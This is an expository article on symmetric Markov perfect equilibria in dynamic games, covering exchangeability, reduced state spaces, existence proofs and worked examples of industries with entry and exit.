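# Symmetric Markov perfect equilibria and the exchangeability assumption in dynamic games with many agents

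## Stochastic games, Markov strategies and symmetry

A symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory for several decision-makers who interact repeatedly as circumstances change. All players follow the same rule, which picks an action from the current circumstances alone, and none gains by switching to another rule. Economists use the concept mostly to study industries in which firms invest, enter and leave. Researchers who train several learning agents as copies of one policy rely on much the same idea. Both fields usually also assume exchangeability, meaning that a player's choice depends on how many rivals are in each situation, not on which ones. This assumption makes equilibria far easier to compute, but it excludes every outcome in which players' roles depend on their identities.

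### The game

A stochastic game runs over many periods, and both the payoffs and the next state depend on the current state and all the players' actions. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) uses a version in which every player has its own state. In the standard example, an industry of $N$ firms, firm $i$'s state $x_i$ is its capacity, with zero for a firm outside the market, and the joint state $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ lists every firm's capacity. In each period firm $i$ takes an action $a_i$. A firm in the market decides how much to invest or whether to leave, and a firm outside decides whether to pay the cost of entering.

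The payoff $\pi_i(x, a)$ is what firm $i$ earns in a period, given the joint state $x$ and the list $a$ of all firms' actions. The transition probability $P(x' \mid x, a)$ is the chance that the next joint state is $x'$. Investment raises a firm's capacity only with some probability, and wear and tear can lower it, so two firms that start with the same capacity and invest the same amount may soon differ in size. Each firm maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \beta^t \pi_{i,t}$, where the discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a unit of profit next period.

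Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* why this list of actions omits prices. A price affects only the current period's profit, so economists solve the pricing game separately in each period and put the resulting profit into $\pi_i$. Only investment needs the dynamic theory, because it affects later profits.

### What a Markov strategy leaves out

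In principle, a firm could base its choice on the industry's entire history, including all past prices, investments, entries and exits. A Markov strategy, or policy, depends only on the current state. In the industry model, the state is the list of firms' capacities. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, show how to find the state when the model doesn't specify it. They group two histories together if every player ranks its possible future plans the same way after both, provided that its rivals also behave the same way after both. The state is the coarsest grouping that meets this condition. Past profits are not part of the state, because they add the same constant to the payoff from every future plan and so don't change the ranking.

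The Markov restriction rules out rewards and punishments for past conduct that did not change the state. Suppose that firms keep prices high, and that each would start a ten-year price war if anyone undercut the others. Undercutting does not change capacities, so a Markov policy must prescribe the same behaviour whether or not it happened, and the price war cannot serve as a punishment. Firms still respond to a plant that a rival built last year, because the plant is part of the current state.

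*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) gives an example of an outcome that the restriction to Markov strategies rules out. Two players take turns, and each player's action stays in place until that player's next turn. Each can cooperate in two ways, $c_1$ and $c_2$, or defect. If player 1 always plays $c_1$ and player 2 always plays $c_2$, they earn 6 and 9 per period, although each would earn 10 if both played $c_2$. Patient players can still sustain this asymmetric path in equilibrium by threatening to defect forever after any deviation. A Markov strategy in this game responds only to the rival's last action, and no equilibrium in Markov strategies produces the path.

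Researchers accept this loss partly for convenience, since Markov strategies leave fewer equilibria to choose among and fewer parameters to estimate, and make the model easy to simulate. Maskin and Tirole also argue on principle that Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, since no player conditions on a variable merely because the others do. These strategies also respect the idea that "bygones are bygones", because players act the same way in any two situations that pose the same strategic problem, however they arrived there.

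Neither reason settles the matter. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein objected, in a passage that Maskin and Tirole quote, that a history-free rule makes behaviour simple but beliefs strange. If a bargainer's equilibrium strategy is always to demand half of the surplus, the other side must expect a demand for half next time, even after seventeen demands in a row for 60 percent. Maskin and Tirole reply that this example suggests players who are unsure of each other's preferences, a case covered by Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which beliefs do respond to behaviour. Their reply works well for doubts about preferences, but less well for a player who knows exactly what the rival wants and is unsure only which strategy the rival has adopted.

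A second objection is that the Markov restriction is fragile. If payoffs change slightly, so that every past event has some tiny effect on future profits, then every history becomes payoff-relevant and the restriction no longer rules out any strategies. Maskin and Tirole answer that small causes should have small effects, so one should look at equilibria of the altered game that are close to the Markov equilibria of the original. They prove that such equilibria exist for almost all games.

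Bhaskar and colleagues give a stronger justification for Markov strategies, though only for games in which one player moves at a time. They show that if at most one player has unlimited memory, only Markov equilibria survive small private shocks to each player's payoffs. The shocks break ties, so a player has a reason to respond to an irrelevant past event only if some later player will respond to it too. That later player needs a still later one who will respond, and this cannot continue indefinitely when memory is limited. The argument fails when players move simultaneously, because two of them can respond to the old event in the same period, each giving the other a reason to do so. Firms in the industry example invest simultaneously, so the case for Markov strategies there still rests on simplicity and convenience.

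### Equilibrium, one player at a time

Fix the policies of all of firm $i$'s rivals and write them $\sigma_{-i}$. What remains is a decision problem for a single firm, since the rivals are now just part of a random environment. Let $V_i(x)$ be the most that firm $i$ can expect to earn, in discounted terms, from joint state $x$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_i(x) = \max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \sigma_{-i}(x)} \Big[ \pi_i(x, a_i, a_{-i}) + \beta \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a_i, a_{-i})\, V_i(x') \Big].$$

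The first term in the brackets is this period's profit. The second sums the values of the possible industry states next period, weighted by their probabilities. The expectation accounts for rivals who randomise. For given rivals' policies the equation has exactly one solution, but that solution changes whenever a rival's policy changes, and each rival faces an equation of the same kind that depends on firm $i$'s policy.

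A Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE) is a list of policies, one per player, in which each player's policy attains the maximum in that player's Bellman equation at every joint state. The policies must therefore be best responses even in states that equilibrium play never reaches, such as one in which all the firms in an industry have become very large at once.

The definition compares a firm's policy only with other choices based on the current state, but a plan that uses the whole history cannot do better. Under any plan for firm $i$, the action prescribed in each period yields a current profit plus $\beta$ times the expected value of $V_i$ next period. This sum cannot exceed $V_i$ today, because $V_i$ today is the maximum over all actions. Applying this inequality repeatedly over $T$ periods shows that expected discounted profits over those periods, plus $\beta^T$ times the expected value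 of $V_i$ at the end, are at most $V_i(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. With bounded payoffs, the $\beta^T$ term goes to zero as $T$ grows. So no plan earns more than $V_i(x_0)$, and the Markov policy that solves the Bellman equation earns exactly that.

If a player's rivals condition only on the current state, the history contains no further information about what they will do. The Markov restriction thus reduces the set of candidate equilibria but not the set of deviations that each candidate must withstand, so every MPE remains an equilibrium when strategies are unrestricted.

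### From Shapley to Ericson and Pakes

Lloyd Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. His games had only two players, with exactly opposed interests, and a positive chance of ending at every step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Fink later extended the existence result to many players with arbitrary payoffs (*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*).

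Economists took up the idea in the 1980s. Maskin and Tirole applied it to competition between a few large firms in two 1988 papers, before their general treatment in 2001. In *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, Ericson and Pakes (1995) then developed the model that the example above follows, in which firms enter, exit and make investments with uncertain returns. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, most applied work on dynamic competition now fits within that framework.

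### Three things called symmetry

The literature uses "symmetric" for three separate properties. The first is that the game has symmetric primitives, meaning that relabelling the players only relabels the payoffs and transition probabilities. For example, if two firms swap capacities and investments, they also swap profits. The second is that all players use the same policy. The third applies to a single policy, which is exchangeable, or "anonymous" in economics, if its choice stays the same when two rivals swap states. In a symmetric profile, all players use the same exchangeable policy.

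Symmetric primitives do not guarantee that players use the same policy in equilibrium, or even that their policies are exchangeable. Consider a shrinking market with three identical firms, A, B and C. In each period, every remaining firm chooses whether to stay or leave for good. A firm earns 2 in a period if it stays alone, loses 1 if it stays alongside at least one other firm, and earns nothing once it has left. It is an equilibrium for each firm to stay if no firm earlier in the alphabet remains, and to leave otherwise.

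This is an MPE. From any starting point, the first remaining firm in the alphabet stays alone and earns 2 per period forever, worth 20 today if $\beta = 0.9$, whereas leaving would give it nothing. Any other firm that tried to stay would lose 1 per period against a rival that never leaves. The firms' policies differ, since A stays and C leaves when all three are present. The policies are also not exchangeable, because B leaves if its only remaining rival is A and stays if that rival is C, even though B faces one active rival and one that has left in both cases.

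A common policy need not be exchangeable. Suppose the three firms sit in a circle, with A on B's left, B on C's left and C on A's left. When two firms remain, each stays if the seat on its left is empty and leaves otherwise, so exactly one stays. While all three are present, each stays with the same probability, about 0.945 when $\beta = 0.9$, which makes staying and leaving equally valuable. This is also an MPE, and all three firms follow the same rule, but the rule distinguishes the rival on the left from the rival on the right. Firms can also have exchangeable policies that differ from each other. In a market with only two firms, every policy is exchangeable because there is no second rival to swap with, but one firm can stay while the other leaves.

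The Markov restriction does not exclude the alphabetical equilibrium. Maskin and Tirole's test groups histories without renaming any player, so B facing A and B facing C are different states because the opponent is different. Exchangeability has to be assumed separately, and it is often assumed implicitly, through the notation. Adlakha and colleagues first restrict themselves to games in which payoffs and transitions depend on rivals only through the fraction of them in each state. They then define a strategy as a function of a player's own state and that fraction, and look for an equilibrium in which every player uses the same function. This notation cannot express the alphabetical rule or the seating rule. Players can differ only through their states. A firm's type can be part of its own state, as Adlakha and colleagues point out, and a single exchangeable policy can then prescribe different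 behaviour for different types.

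## Exchangeable policies and the reduced state space

### The permutation condition

One equation captures a symmetric profile. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite (2010) state it in *Computable Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, a refinement of the industry model of Ericson and Pakes. Let $\tau$ be any permutation of the players. A list of policies satisfies the condition if

$$\sigma_i(x_{\tau(1)}, \dots, x_{\tau(N)}) = \sigma_{\tau(i)}(x_1, \dots, x_N)$$

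for every player $i$, every permutation $\tau$ and every joint state $x$. On the left-hand side, player $i$ occupies the state that player $\tau(i)$ had in $x$, and the permutation has moved everyone else's state in the same way. Player $i$ must then do what player $\tau(i)$ would have done in $x$.

Suppose that players $i$ and $j$ are in the same state, and let $\tau$ swap them. The joint state does not change, so the condition becomes $\sigma_i(x) = \sigma_j(x)$, and players in the same state act alike. Now let $\tau$ swap two of player $i$'s rivals. By the condition, $\sigma_i$ takes the same value at $x$ and at the joint state in which the two rivals have traded states, so the swap does not affect player $i$'s action. Swapping players 1 and $i$ shows that $\sigma_i(x)$ equals player 1's action when the two have traded states, so player 1's policy determines everyone else's.

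In the example that Doraszelski and Satterthwaite use, a firm in state 3 faces rivals in states 1, 3, 3 and 6. It needs to know only how many rivals are in each state, and the two rivals in state 3 make the same choice as it does. The five firms can occupy these states in 20 different orders, so separate policies for the five firms would need 100 entries in total. Under the permutation condition, three entries are enough, one for each of the states 1, 3 and 6.

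The alphabetical equilibrium and the seating rule from the shrinking market both fail the condition, because active firms are all in the same state but do not always act alike. For policies that randomise, "acting alike" means choosing with the same probabilities, so two identical firms that each toss a coin can still end up in different positions.

### How much smaller the table becomes

Let every player have $M+1$ own states, for instance $M$ levels of capacity and a zero for firms outside the market. There are $(M+1)^N$ joint states. An exchangeable policy needs only the player's own state and the number of rivals in each state. To count the possible rival profiles, picture each one as a row of $N-1$ marks, one per rival, with $M$ dividers separating the $M+1$ states. The row has $M+N-1$ positions, and choosing which $N-1$ of them hold marks fixes the profile. The reduced state space therefore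 has

$$(M+1)\binom{M+N-1}{N-1}$$

elements. A player gives up nothing by working with this smaller table as long as its rivals do the same and the game has symmetric primitives. The following figures are for ten own states.

| Players | Joint states | Reduced states | Unordered industry structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 7,150 | 2,002 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 486,200 | 92,378 |
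| 20 | $10^{20}$ | 69,069,000 | 10,015,005 |

With two players, the reduction does not lower the number of states, because each player has only one rival. But one policy now replaces $N$, which halves the number of entries for two players and, for ten players, cuts it by a factor of ten on top of the reduction in states. The full ten-player problem has $10^{11}$ entries, about 200,000 times as many as the reduced one.

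The last column counts industry structures, which are easy to confuse with reduced states because the economics literature usually quotes this count. An industry structure lists how many firms are in each state, without singling out the firm making the decision. Pakes and McGuire (2001), in *Stochastic Algorithms, Symmetric Markov Perfect Equilibrium, and the 'Curse' of Dimensionality*, give the number of structures, $\binom{K+n-1}{n}$, as the bound on the number of states for $n$ firms with $K$ own states each. A policy in their model still depends on the pair $(i, s)$, where $i$ is the firm's own state and $s$ is the structure, so each structure needs one policy entry for every occupied state. The structure in the example above, with firms in states 1, 3, 3, 3 and 6, needs three. The average over all structures with five firms and ten states is about 3.6, the ratio of 7,150 to 2,002.

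Doraszelski and Judd (2012), in *Avoiding the curse of dimensionality in dynamic stochastic games*, describe the standard method, which stores only joint states sorted in ascending order, with one column per player. If the firms are in states 1, 1 and 3 and the first moves up to state 2, the program sorts the new state (2, 1, 3) into (1, 2, 3) and finds the first firm's value in the second column. Firms tied in the same state each have a column, so some entries are duplicates. With five firms and ten own states, 2,860 of the 10,010 entries are unnecessary. Sorting does not make the tied entries equal, and Doraszelski and Judd point out that for two firms one must also require $V_1(1,1) = V_2(1,1)$. Without that requirement, the program can converge to policies in which two identical firms behave differently, which violates the permutation condition.

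For a fixed number $K$ of own states, the reduced table grows polynomially in the number of players, while the full table grows exponentially. Exchangeability helps much less when each firm has several characteristics because, as Pakes and McGuire note, $K$ multiplies with each one. If each of five firms has a capacity and a quality, with ten levels of each, then $K$ is 100 and the reduced table has about 442 million entries. The reduced table is also too large to store when there are many firms with a single, finely divided state. Twenty firms with 40 own states produce about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ reduced states, which would fill some 300 million gigabytes at eight bytes each.

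### Writing the policy down without a table

When the table is too large, researchers replace it with a formula whose inputs do not depend on the order of the rivals. The list of counts is the most direct input, but with 40 own states it has 40 entries, most of them zero when there are few rivals. Moments are often more compact. For a one-dimensional state such as capacity, they are the sum of the rivals' states, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on.

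A sufficiently long list of moments loses no information. Fukasawa (2025), in *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables*, proves that if there are at most $N$ players, an exchangeable policy $\sigma$ has the form

$$\sigma(x_i, x_{-i}) = \psi\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} x_j,\ \sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2,\ \dots,\ \sum_{j \neq i} x_j^{N-1}\Big)$$

for some continuous function $\psi$. The reason is that $N-1$ such sums determine $N-1$ numbers up to their order. If two rivals' capacities add up to 7 and their squares to 37, the product of the capacities is $(49 - 37)/2 = 6$, so the capacities are 1 and 6. The sums do not reveal which rival has which, and an exchangeable policy has no use for that information.

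The theorem requires the policy to be continuous and the states to lie in a closed and bounded set of non-negative numbers. On a finite grid of capacities every function is continuous, so the continuity requirement excludes nothing. When capacity varies continuously, it excludes, for example, a policy under which a firm leaves the market for certain as soon as its rivals' total capacity passes a threshold. Fukasawa also lets the number of players differ between markets. A rival in state zero adds nothing to any of the sums, so a market with such a rival and a market without it give $\psi$ identical inputs. The theorem therefore requires either that no state equals zero or that a rival in state zero has no influence on the policy. A potential entrant can easily influence the firms already in the market, so Fukasawa makes every state nonzero by relabeling, for instance replacing $x$ by $e^x$.

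With several characteristics per player, the list must include sums of products as well as sums of powers. For $I$ characteristics, it contains $\binom{N-1+I}{I} - 1$ sums. With three firms that differ in price and quality, there are five: the sums of prices, qualities, squared prices, squared qualities, and price times quality. With twenty firms and three characteristics, there are 1,539.

The exact version of the theorem does little to simplify the problem, since it replaces $N-1$ rival states with $N-1$ sums. The practical gain comes from keeping only the first few sums. Fukasawa expects the higher moments to add little in many applications, but the theorem gives no bound on the error. Ryan's study of the cement industry, which Fukasawa cites, made investment depend only on the sum of competitors' capacity. That treats rivals with capacities 1 and 6 the same as rivals with capacities 3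 and 4, though a firm might respond differently to one dominant rival than to two mid-sized ones. The two pairs will also invest differently, so individual capacities help predict tomorrow's total even when today's total is known. A model in which firms track only a few moments, such as the moment-based Markov equilibrium of Ifrach and Weintraub, therefore generally only approximates the original game.

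Exchangeability can greatly reduce the number of coefficients in a polynomial approximation. In *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets*, Monardo (2026) studies consumer demand, which is a static problem, but the same algebra applies to policies. Monardo assumes that a product's demand depends on its competitors' prices and market shares but not on which competitor has which. With at least three competitors, a cubic polynomial in one variable per competitor then has seven coefficients, however many competitors there are. Its terms are $1$, $S_1$, $S_1^2$, $S_2$, $S_1^3$, $S_1 S_2$ and $S_3$, where $S_k$ is the sum of the variables' $k$-th powers. For 24 products, an older method that imposes symmetry on a general polynomial through constraints needs 9,200 coefficients, and the polynomial without symmetry needs about $7 \times 10^{13}$. Both of these polynomials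 allow powers up to three in each variable separately, so part of the gap comes from their extra terms and not from symmetry.

Neural networks offer a way to avoid choosing the moments in advance. Zaheer and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 under the name "deep sets". One network $\phi$ processes each rival's state separately, using the same weights every time. The program adds up the outputs and passes the sum, with the player's own state, to another network $\rho$, so that the policy is

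$$\rho\Big(x_i, \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(x_j)\Big).$$

Because addition ignores order, the policy is exchangeable for any weights, and the network does not have to learn that rivals are interchangeable. The power sums above are the special case in which $\phi(x)$ is the list $x, x^2, \dots, x^{N-1}$. Training can instead find a shorter list of sums that suits the problem. Macroeconomists use this idea for economies with a large number of households, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) lists one such method under the heading of generalized moments.

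Theory also supports this design, under different conditions. Fukasawa reports a result of Wagstaff and colleagues that, for one-dimensional states between 0 and 1, some continuous $\phi$ with $J$ outputs is enough to represent every continuous exchangeable function of up to $J$ states, with no special condition at zero. However, nobody knows $\phi$ explicitly, and the sums for different numbers of players must fall in separate regions, which makes the outer function harder to approximate. Both theorems guarantee that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it.

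### Games in which the state belongs to nobody

In the industry game each player has its own state, which moves with it under relabelling. If firms A and B trade names, A's capacity becomes B's, and the joint state changes from $(x_A, x_B)$ to $(x_B, x_A)$. In symbols, the game then has symmetric primitives if

$$\pi_i(x_\tau, a_\tau) = \pi_{\tau(i)}(x, a), \qquad P(x'_\tau \mid x_\tau, a_\tau) = P(x' \mid x, a),$$

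where $x_\tau$ is the list $(x_{\tau(1)}, \dots, x_{\tau(N)})$, and likewise for $a_\tau$ and $x'_\tau$.

Other games have only a common state, such as the stock of fish in a lake that several fleets share. Trading names leaves the stock where it is. The usual definition of symmetry for such games keeps the state $s$ fixed and permutes only the actions:

$$\pi_i(s, a_\tau) = \pi_{\tau(i)}(s, a), \qquad P(s' \mid s, a_\tau) = P(s' \mid s, a).$$

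Here rivals have no states of their own to swap, so exchangeability does not shrink the state space. The only saving is that one policy replaces $N$. A common policy is also much more restrictive here than in the industry game. At each stock level, all fleets must choose with the same probabilities, whereas firms with a common policy can behave differently when their capacities differ. Many games have both individual and common states. For example, if industry demand varies over time, relabelling the firms permutes their capacities but does not change demand.

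Applying the wrong definition can misclassify a game. The shrinking market has three identical firms, but one could describe its state as a single common object, the set of firms that remain. In the state "only A remains", A earns 2 by staying and B earns nothing whatever it does, so the game is asymmetric under the fixed-state definition even though the firms are interchangeable. Every race to build capacity also fails this definition of symmetry, because the next state depends on which firm invested.

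In *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, Ablin and Cohen (2025) compare three definitions of symmetry for two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of periods and a common state. The definition that looks weakest requires the expected total payoff to change sign when the players swap Markov policies. A stronger one requires the same for policies that depend on the whole history. The third requires that, in every state, swapping the two actions changes the sign of that period's payoff, and it places no condition on how the state moves.

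Ablin and Cohen prove that the local definition is the broadest, up to a shift of payoffs between periods, even though it constrains every state separately. Any game that satisfies the condition on Markov policies becomes locally symmetric after such a shift, which does not change the total expected payoff under any pair of policies. But a locally symmetric game need not satisfy the condition on Markov policies. Suppose that nobody earns anything in the opening period, and that the players then play rock-paper-scissors if player 1 chose $a$ and player 2 chose $b$, while otherwise the game ends. Every state is locally symmetric. If player 1 uses the policy "$a$, then rock" and player 2 uses "$b$, then scissors", player 1 wins 1. If they trade policies, the opening choices become $b$ and $a$, the game ends, and player 2 wins nothing.

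The condition on history-dependent policies is the most restrictive. Ablin and Cohen show that under it, once the two players have chosen different actions, nothing they do afterwards can affect the expected remaining payoff. Consider a history in which player 1 chose $a$ and player 2 chose $b$, and change what the policies prescribe after it. When the players trade policies, the opening actions are $b$ and $a$, so play never reaches that history and the change has no effect on the total. The total must be the same before and after the trade, so the change cannot have had an effect before the trade either. Even rock-paper-scissors played twice fails this condition, because the definition has the players trade policies but keeps their original names in the history. It would pass if histories were swapped along with the players, as capacities must be, so that each policy read the history as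 "what I did" and "what my opponent did".

Ablin and Cohen conclude that local symmetry is the most general of the three definitions and is enough for a player in their setting. A player who uses a safe strategy in every state expects at least zero in each period, whichever state comes next, so asymmetric transitions do no harm. This argument relies on the players having opposed interests. Suppose instead that each player can pay 1 to "push", and that only player 1's push moves the game to a state in which both earn 5. Payoffs in every state are symmetric, but player 2 never has a reason to push and a patient player 1 does, so the two cannot share an equilibrium policy. With general payoffs, the transitions must be symmetric too. Earlier definitions by Flesch and colleagues and by Yongacoglu and colleagues require this, which Ablin and Cohen regard as a limitation.

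### Exchangeability as a restriction on data

Exchangeability also makes policies easier to estimate. Many empirical studies of industries first estimate policies from observed choices and then look for the costs and profits that would make those choices optimal. With five firms and ten own states, separate policies would require estimates at half a million combinations of firm and joint state. A common exchangeable policy requires 7,150, and every market provides five observations of that policy per period. Fukasawa's theorem also lets researchers pool markets with different numbers of firms in one formula. The theorem implies that one function $\psi$ can describe a firm's behavior in markets with two and three competitors, but the behavior need not be similar in both.

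Observed choices generally cannot separate how much a firm values the future from how much it earns today, so most studies fix the discount factor, typically between 0.9 and 0.99 a year. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) show that the two can be separated if payoffs are exchangeable, meaning that a firm's profit does not change when its rivals trade actions. They also make two standard assumptions, that the payoff from one action (usually staying out) is known and that rivals' past actions do not affect current profit.

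Consider three firms that each decide whether to operate. Firm 1's two rivals can produce four combinations of actions, but only three different numbers of operating rivals. Exchangeability equates firm 1's profit in the two cases where exactly one rival operates. This gives one equation for each combination of market size and firm 1's past action, so three market sizes give six equations, in which the only unknown is firm 1's discount factor. With two firms, exchangeability would give no such equations. Hao and colleagues calculate an example in which the firms' discount factors are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. They report detailed results for firms 1 and 2, and each firm's six equations share exactly one solution between 0 and 1, the true value. The calculation uses the model's exact choice probabilities, so it shows what could be learned from unlimited data, not how precise an estimate from a real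 industry would be.

The three firms in this example also differ in their fixed costs, and the method needs differences of this kind. If firm 1's two rivals followed the same exchangeable policy, swapping them would change nothing in the data, so the payoffs recovered for firm 1 would be exchangeable under any assumed discount factor. The six equations would then hold for every discount factor and could not identify it.

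The same equations can be used to test the assumptions behind them. If those assumptions are false, six equations in one unknown will have a common solution only by coincidence, so if no discount factor comes close to solving all six, allowing for sampling error, at least one assumption is wrong. Hao and colleagues do not apply this test to market data. A simpler test, of exchangeable policies, needs no model of profits. It compares how often a firm invests, enters or leaves in joint states that differ only in which rival is in which state. The two tests can disagree. In the three-firm example, payoffs are exchangeable, but firm 1 should respond differently when its past competitor was the patient rival than when it was the impatient one.

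Rejecting exchangeability need not mean that firms' strategies depend on their identities. Two rivals with equal capacity may have different costs that the researcher does not observe, and a policy that is exchangeable in the full state then appears to depend on identity. A test can also miss strategies that do depend on identity. Suppose a market has room for one of two identical firms, and the first stays in half of all towns and the second in the other half. Each firm stays half of the time, just as it would if both tossed coins. Only the joint outcomes distinguish the two cases, because both firms would stay in a quarter of the towns with independent coin tosses and in none with fixed roles.

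## When a symmetric equilibrium exists

The reduced table is worth computing only if at least one policy in it is an equilibrium policy. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite (2003) prove that such a policy exists in a broad class of industry models. Their paper, *Foundations of Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, is an earlier version of the paper that states the permutation condition. The two-firm game worked through below is a counterexample to Ericson and Pakes's assertion that their model always has a symmetric equilibrium in which no firm randomises.

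### The proof

The model has finitely many firms, each with finitely many possible states, and it has bounded profits, a discount factor below 1 and symmetric primitives. Profits and transition probabilities vary continuously with the firms' actions. The proof also relies on a more demanding assumption, that a firm always has exactly one best action, whatever its rivals do and however much it values each possible future state.

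Take any exchangeable policy $u$ and let all of firm 1's rivals follow it. To predict what they will do, firm 1 has to look at the industry from each rival's position. If firm 1 is in state 3 and its rivals are in states 1, 3, 3 and 6, then the rival in state 1 faces competitors in states 3, 3, 3 and 6, and $u$ specifies what a firm does there. Firm 1 can work this out for every rival from its own state $k$ and the counts $s$ of rivals in each state. Its own action $a$ and these predictions fix the probabilities of next period's own state $k'$ and counts $s'$. Firm 1 therefore has an ordinary decision problem on the reduced state space:

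$$V_u(k,s) = \max_a\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\,\pi(k,s,a) + \beta\, V_u(k',s')\,\big].$$

The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses for $V_u$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, the right-hand sides they produce differ by at most $\beta d$, so repeated substitution drives the difference to zero.

Now let $B(u)$ be the policy that picks the maximising action in each reduced state. Because the best action is unique, $B$ assigns exactly one reply to each $u$, and that reply varies continuously with $u$. A policy lists an investment level and a probability of staying in the market for each reduced state. Each of these numbers lies between fixed limits, so the set of policies is a closed box. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a closed box into itself has a fixed point, so some policy $u^*$ satisfies $B(u^*) = u^*$. This policy is the best reply to rivals who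 all use it, so every firm can adopt it, applying it to its own state and the counts of the others.

The fixed point establishes only that $u^*$ is optimal among policies on the reduced space. In the full game, firm 1 could also react differently to a large firm B than to a large firm C, so the proof must still show that it gains nothing by doing so. For every joint state $x$, let $W(x) = V_{u^*}(x_1, s)$, where $s$ counts the rivals in $x$. If $W$ satisfies firm 1's Bellman equation in the full game and $u^*$ attains the maximum there, then no policy of any kind does better.

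The argument begins with joint states in which firm 1's rivals appear in ascending order, such as 3 for firm 1 and 1, 3, 3, 6 for the others. Each reduced state corresponds to exactly one such joint state. Firm 1 has the same actions, profits and probabilities in that state as in the reduced problem, so the equation holds there.

If the rivals are then shuffled into states 6, 3, 1 and 3, each still acts on its own state and the counts, so the firm now in state 6 does what the firm previously in state 6 did. Because the primitives are symmetric, firm 1's profit is unchanged, and each possible joint state next period is a shuffled version of one that was possible before, with the same probability. $W$ is the same for both versions. Each action is therefore worth the same to firm 1 as before, and the same action is best.

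Finally, because the primitives are symmetric, any other firm $n$'s problem in the original joint state is identical to firm 1's problem after the two firms' states are swapped. The previous steps give the solution to that problem.

If a player's rivals all follow one exchangeable policy, the player loses nothing by ignoring their identities. A symmetric equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the unrestricted game, in which each player can tell its rivals apart. A player also gains nothing by using the whole history, as in any Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE).

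With this result, one can check a proposed symmetric equilibrium of ten firms, each with ten possible states, by solving one firm's decision problem on 486,200 reduced states, even though a firm could deviate to any policy on the ten billion joint states.

When two actions are equally good, a firm may choose one against B and the other against C, so some best replies distinguish between rivals, but at least one best reply does not. This is guaranteed only if the rivals themselves play symmetrically. In the alphabetical equilibrium of the shrinking market, firm B would do worse by treating A and C alike, because it would either give up a monopoly against C or make losses against A.

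Only the fixed-point step uses the assumption of a unique best action. If players choose from finitely many actions and may randomise, they can have several best replies, but any mixture of best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions that return a convex set instead of a point, then guarantees a fixed point, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. A game with finitely many players, states and actions and symmetric primitives therefore has a symmetric equilibrium if players may randomise. John Nash proved the same for finite one-shot games in 1951.

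### The exit game

A symmetric equilibrium sometimes requires firms to randomise. In Doraszelski and Satterthwaite's exit game, two identical firms share a market that can support only one. Each period, both firms collect their profit, and then each decides whether to stay or to leave for good for a scrap value. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, each firm earns 1 per period in a duopoly, a monopolist earns 3, and the scrap value is 15.

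A monopolist that stays forever is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. It never wants to leave, because its discounted future profits are worth $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ and the scrap value is only 15. If both firms stay in the duopoly forever, each is worth 10, but either could get $1 + 15 = 16$ by leaving at once. If both leave at once, each is worth 16, but either could get $1 + 27 = 28$ by staying. So there is no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies.

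In a symmetric equilibrium with randomisation, each firm must be indifferent between the two choices, or it would not toss a coin. Leaving is worth 16, so the duopoly itself must be worth 16 to each firm. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the rival stays. Staying is as good as taking the scrap value if

$$0.9\,\big(16\,\xi + 30\,(1-\xi)\big) = 15,$$

which gives $\xi = 20/21$, or about 0.952. Each firm leaves with a probability just under 5 percent per period. The duopoly lasts almost eleven periods on average, and once in 41 cases both firms leave simultaneously and abandon a market that could have supported one of them.

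The game also has two asymmetric equilibria without randomisation, in which one firm stays and the other leaves at once. The firm that stays is worth 28. The firm that leaves is worth 16, and waiting one more period before leaving would give it only $1 + 0.9 \times 16 = 15.4$. Compared with the symmetric equilibrium, one firm gains 12 and the other loses nothing, so the symmetric outcome is Pareto-dominated. In the symmetric equilibrium, the firms lose the whole value of the monopoly by waiting for each other to leave. A more valuable monopoly would not help them. If the monopoly profit were 4 instead of 3, each firm would stay with probability 0.972 and would still be worth 16.

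Doraszelski and Satterthwaite nevertheless consider a symmetric equilibrium especially convincing for industries with entry and exit, because often nothing distinguishes one entrant from another. Their argument is persuasive here, since both firms would like to be the one that stays and the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Private shocks in place of coins

The exit game is also awkward to compute. The standard algorithm for these models, by Pakes and McGuire, searches for policies without randomisation. Each round updates a firm's policy and value using the rival's policy and the firm's value from the previous round. If the previous round prescribed leaving the duopoly for both firms, a firm that stays expects to become a monopolist, so the algorithm prescribes staying and values the duopoly at 28. In the next round the rival stays too, and the value falls to 26.2, then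 to 24.6, and continues towards 10. After eleven rounds of "stay" the value has fallen to 16.3, the future is worth less than the scrap value, and the algorithm prescribes leaving. The value becomes 16 and the cycle repeats indefinitely, because the game has no symmetric equilibrium without randomisation.

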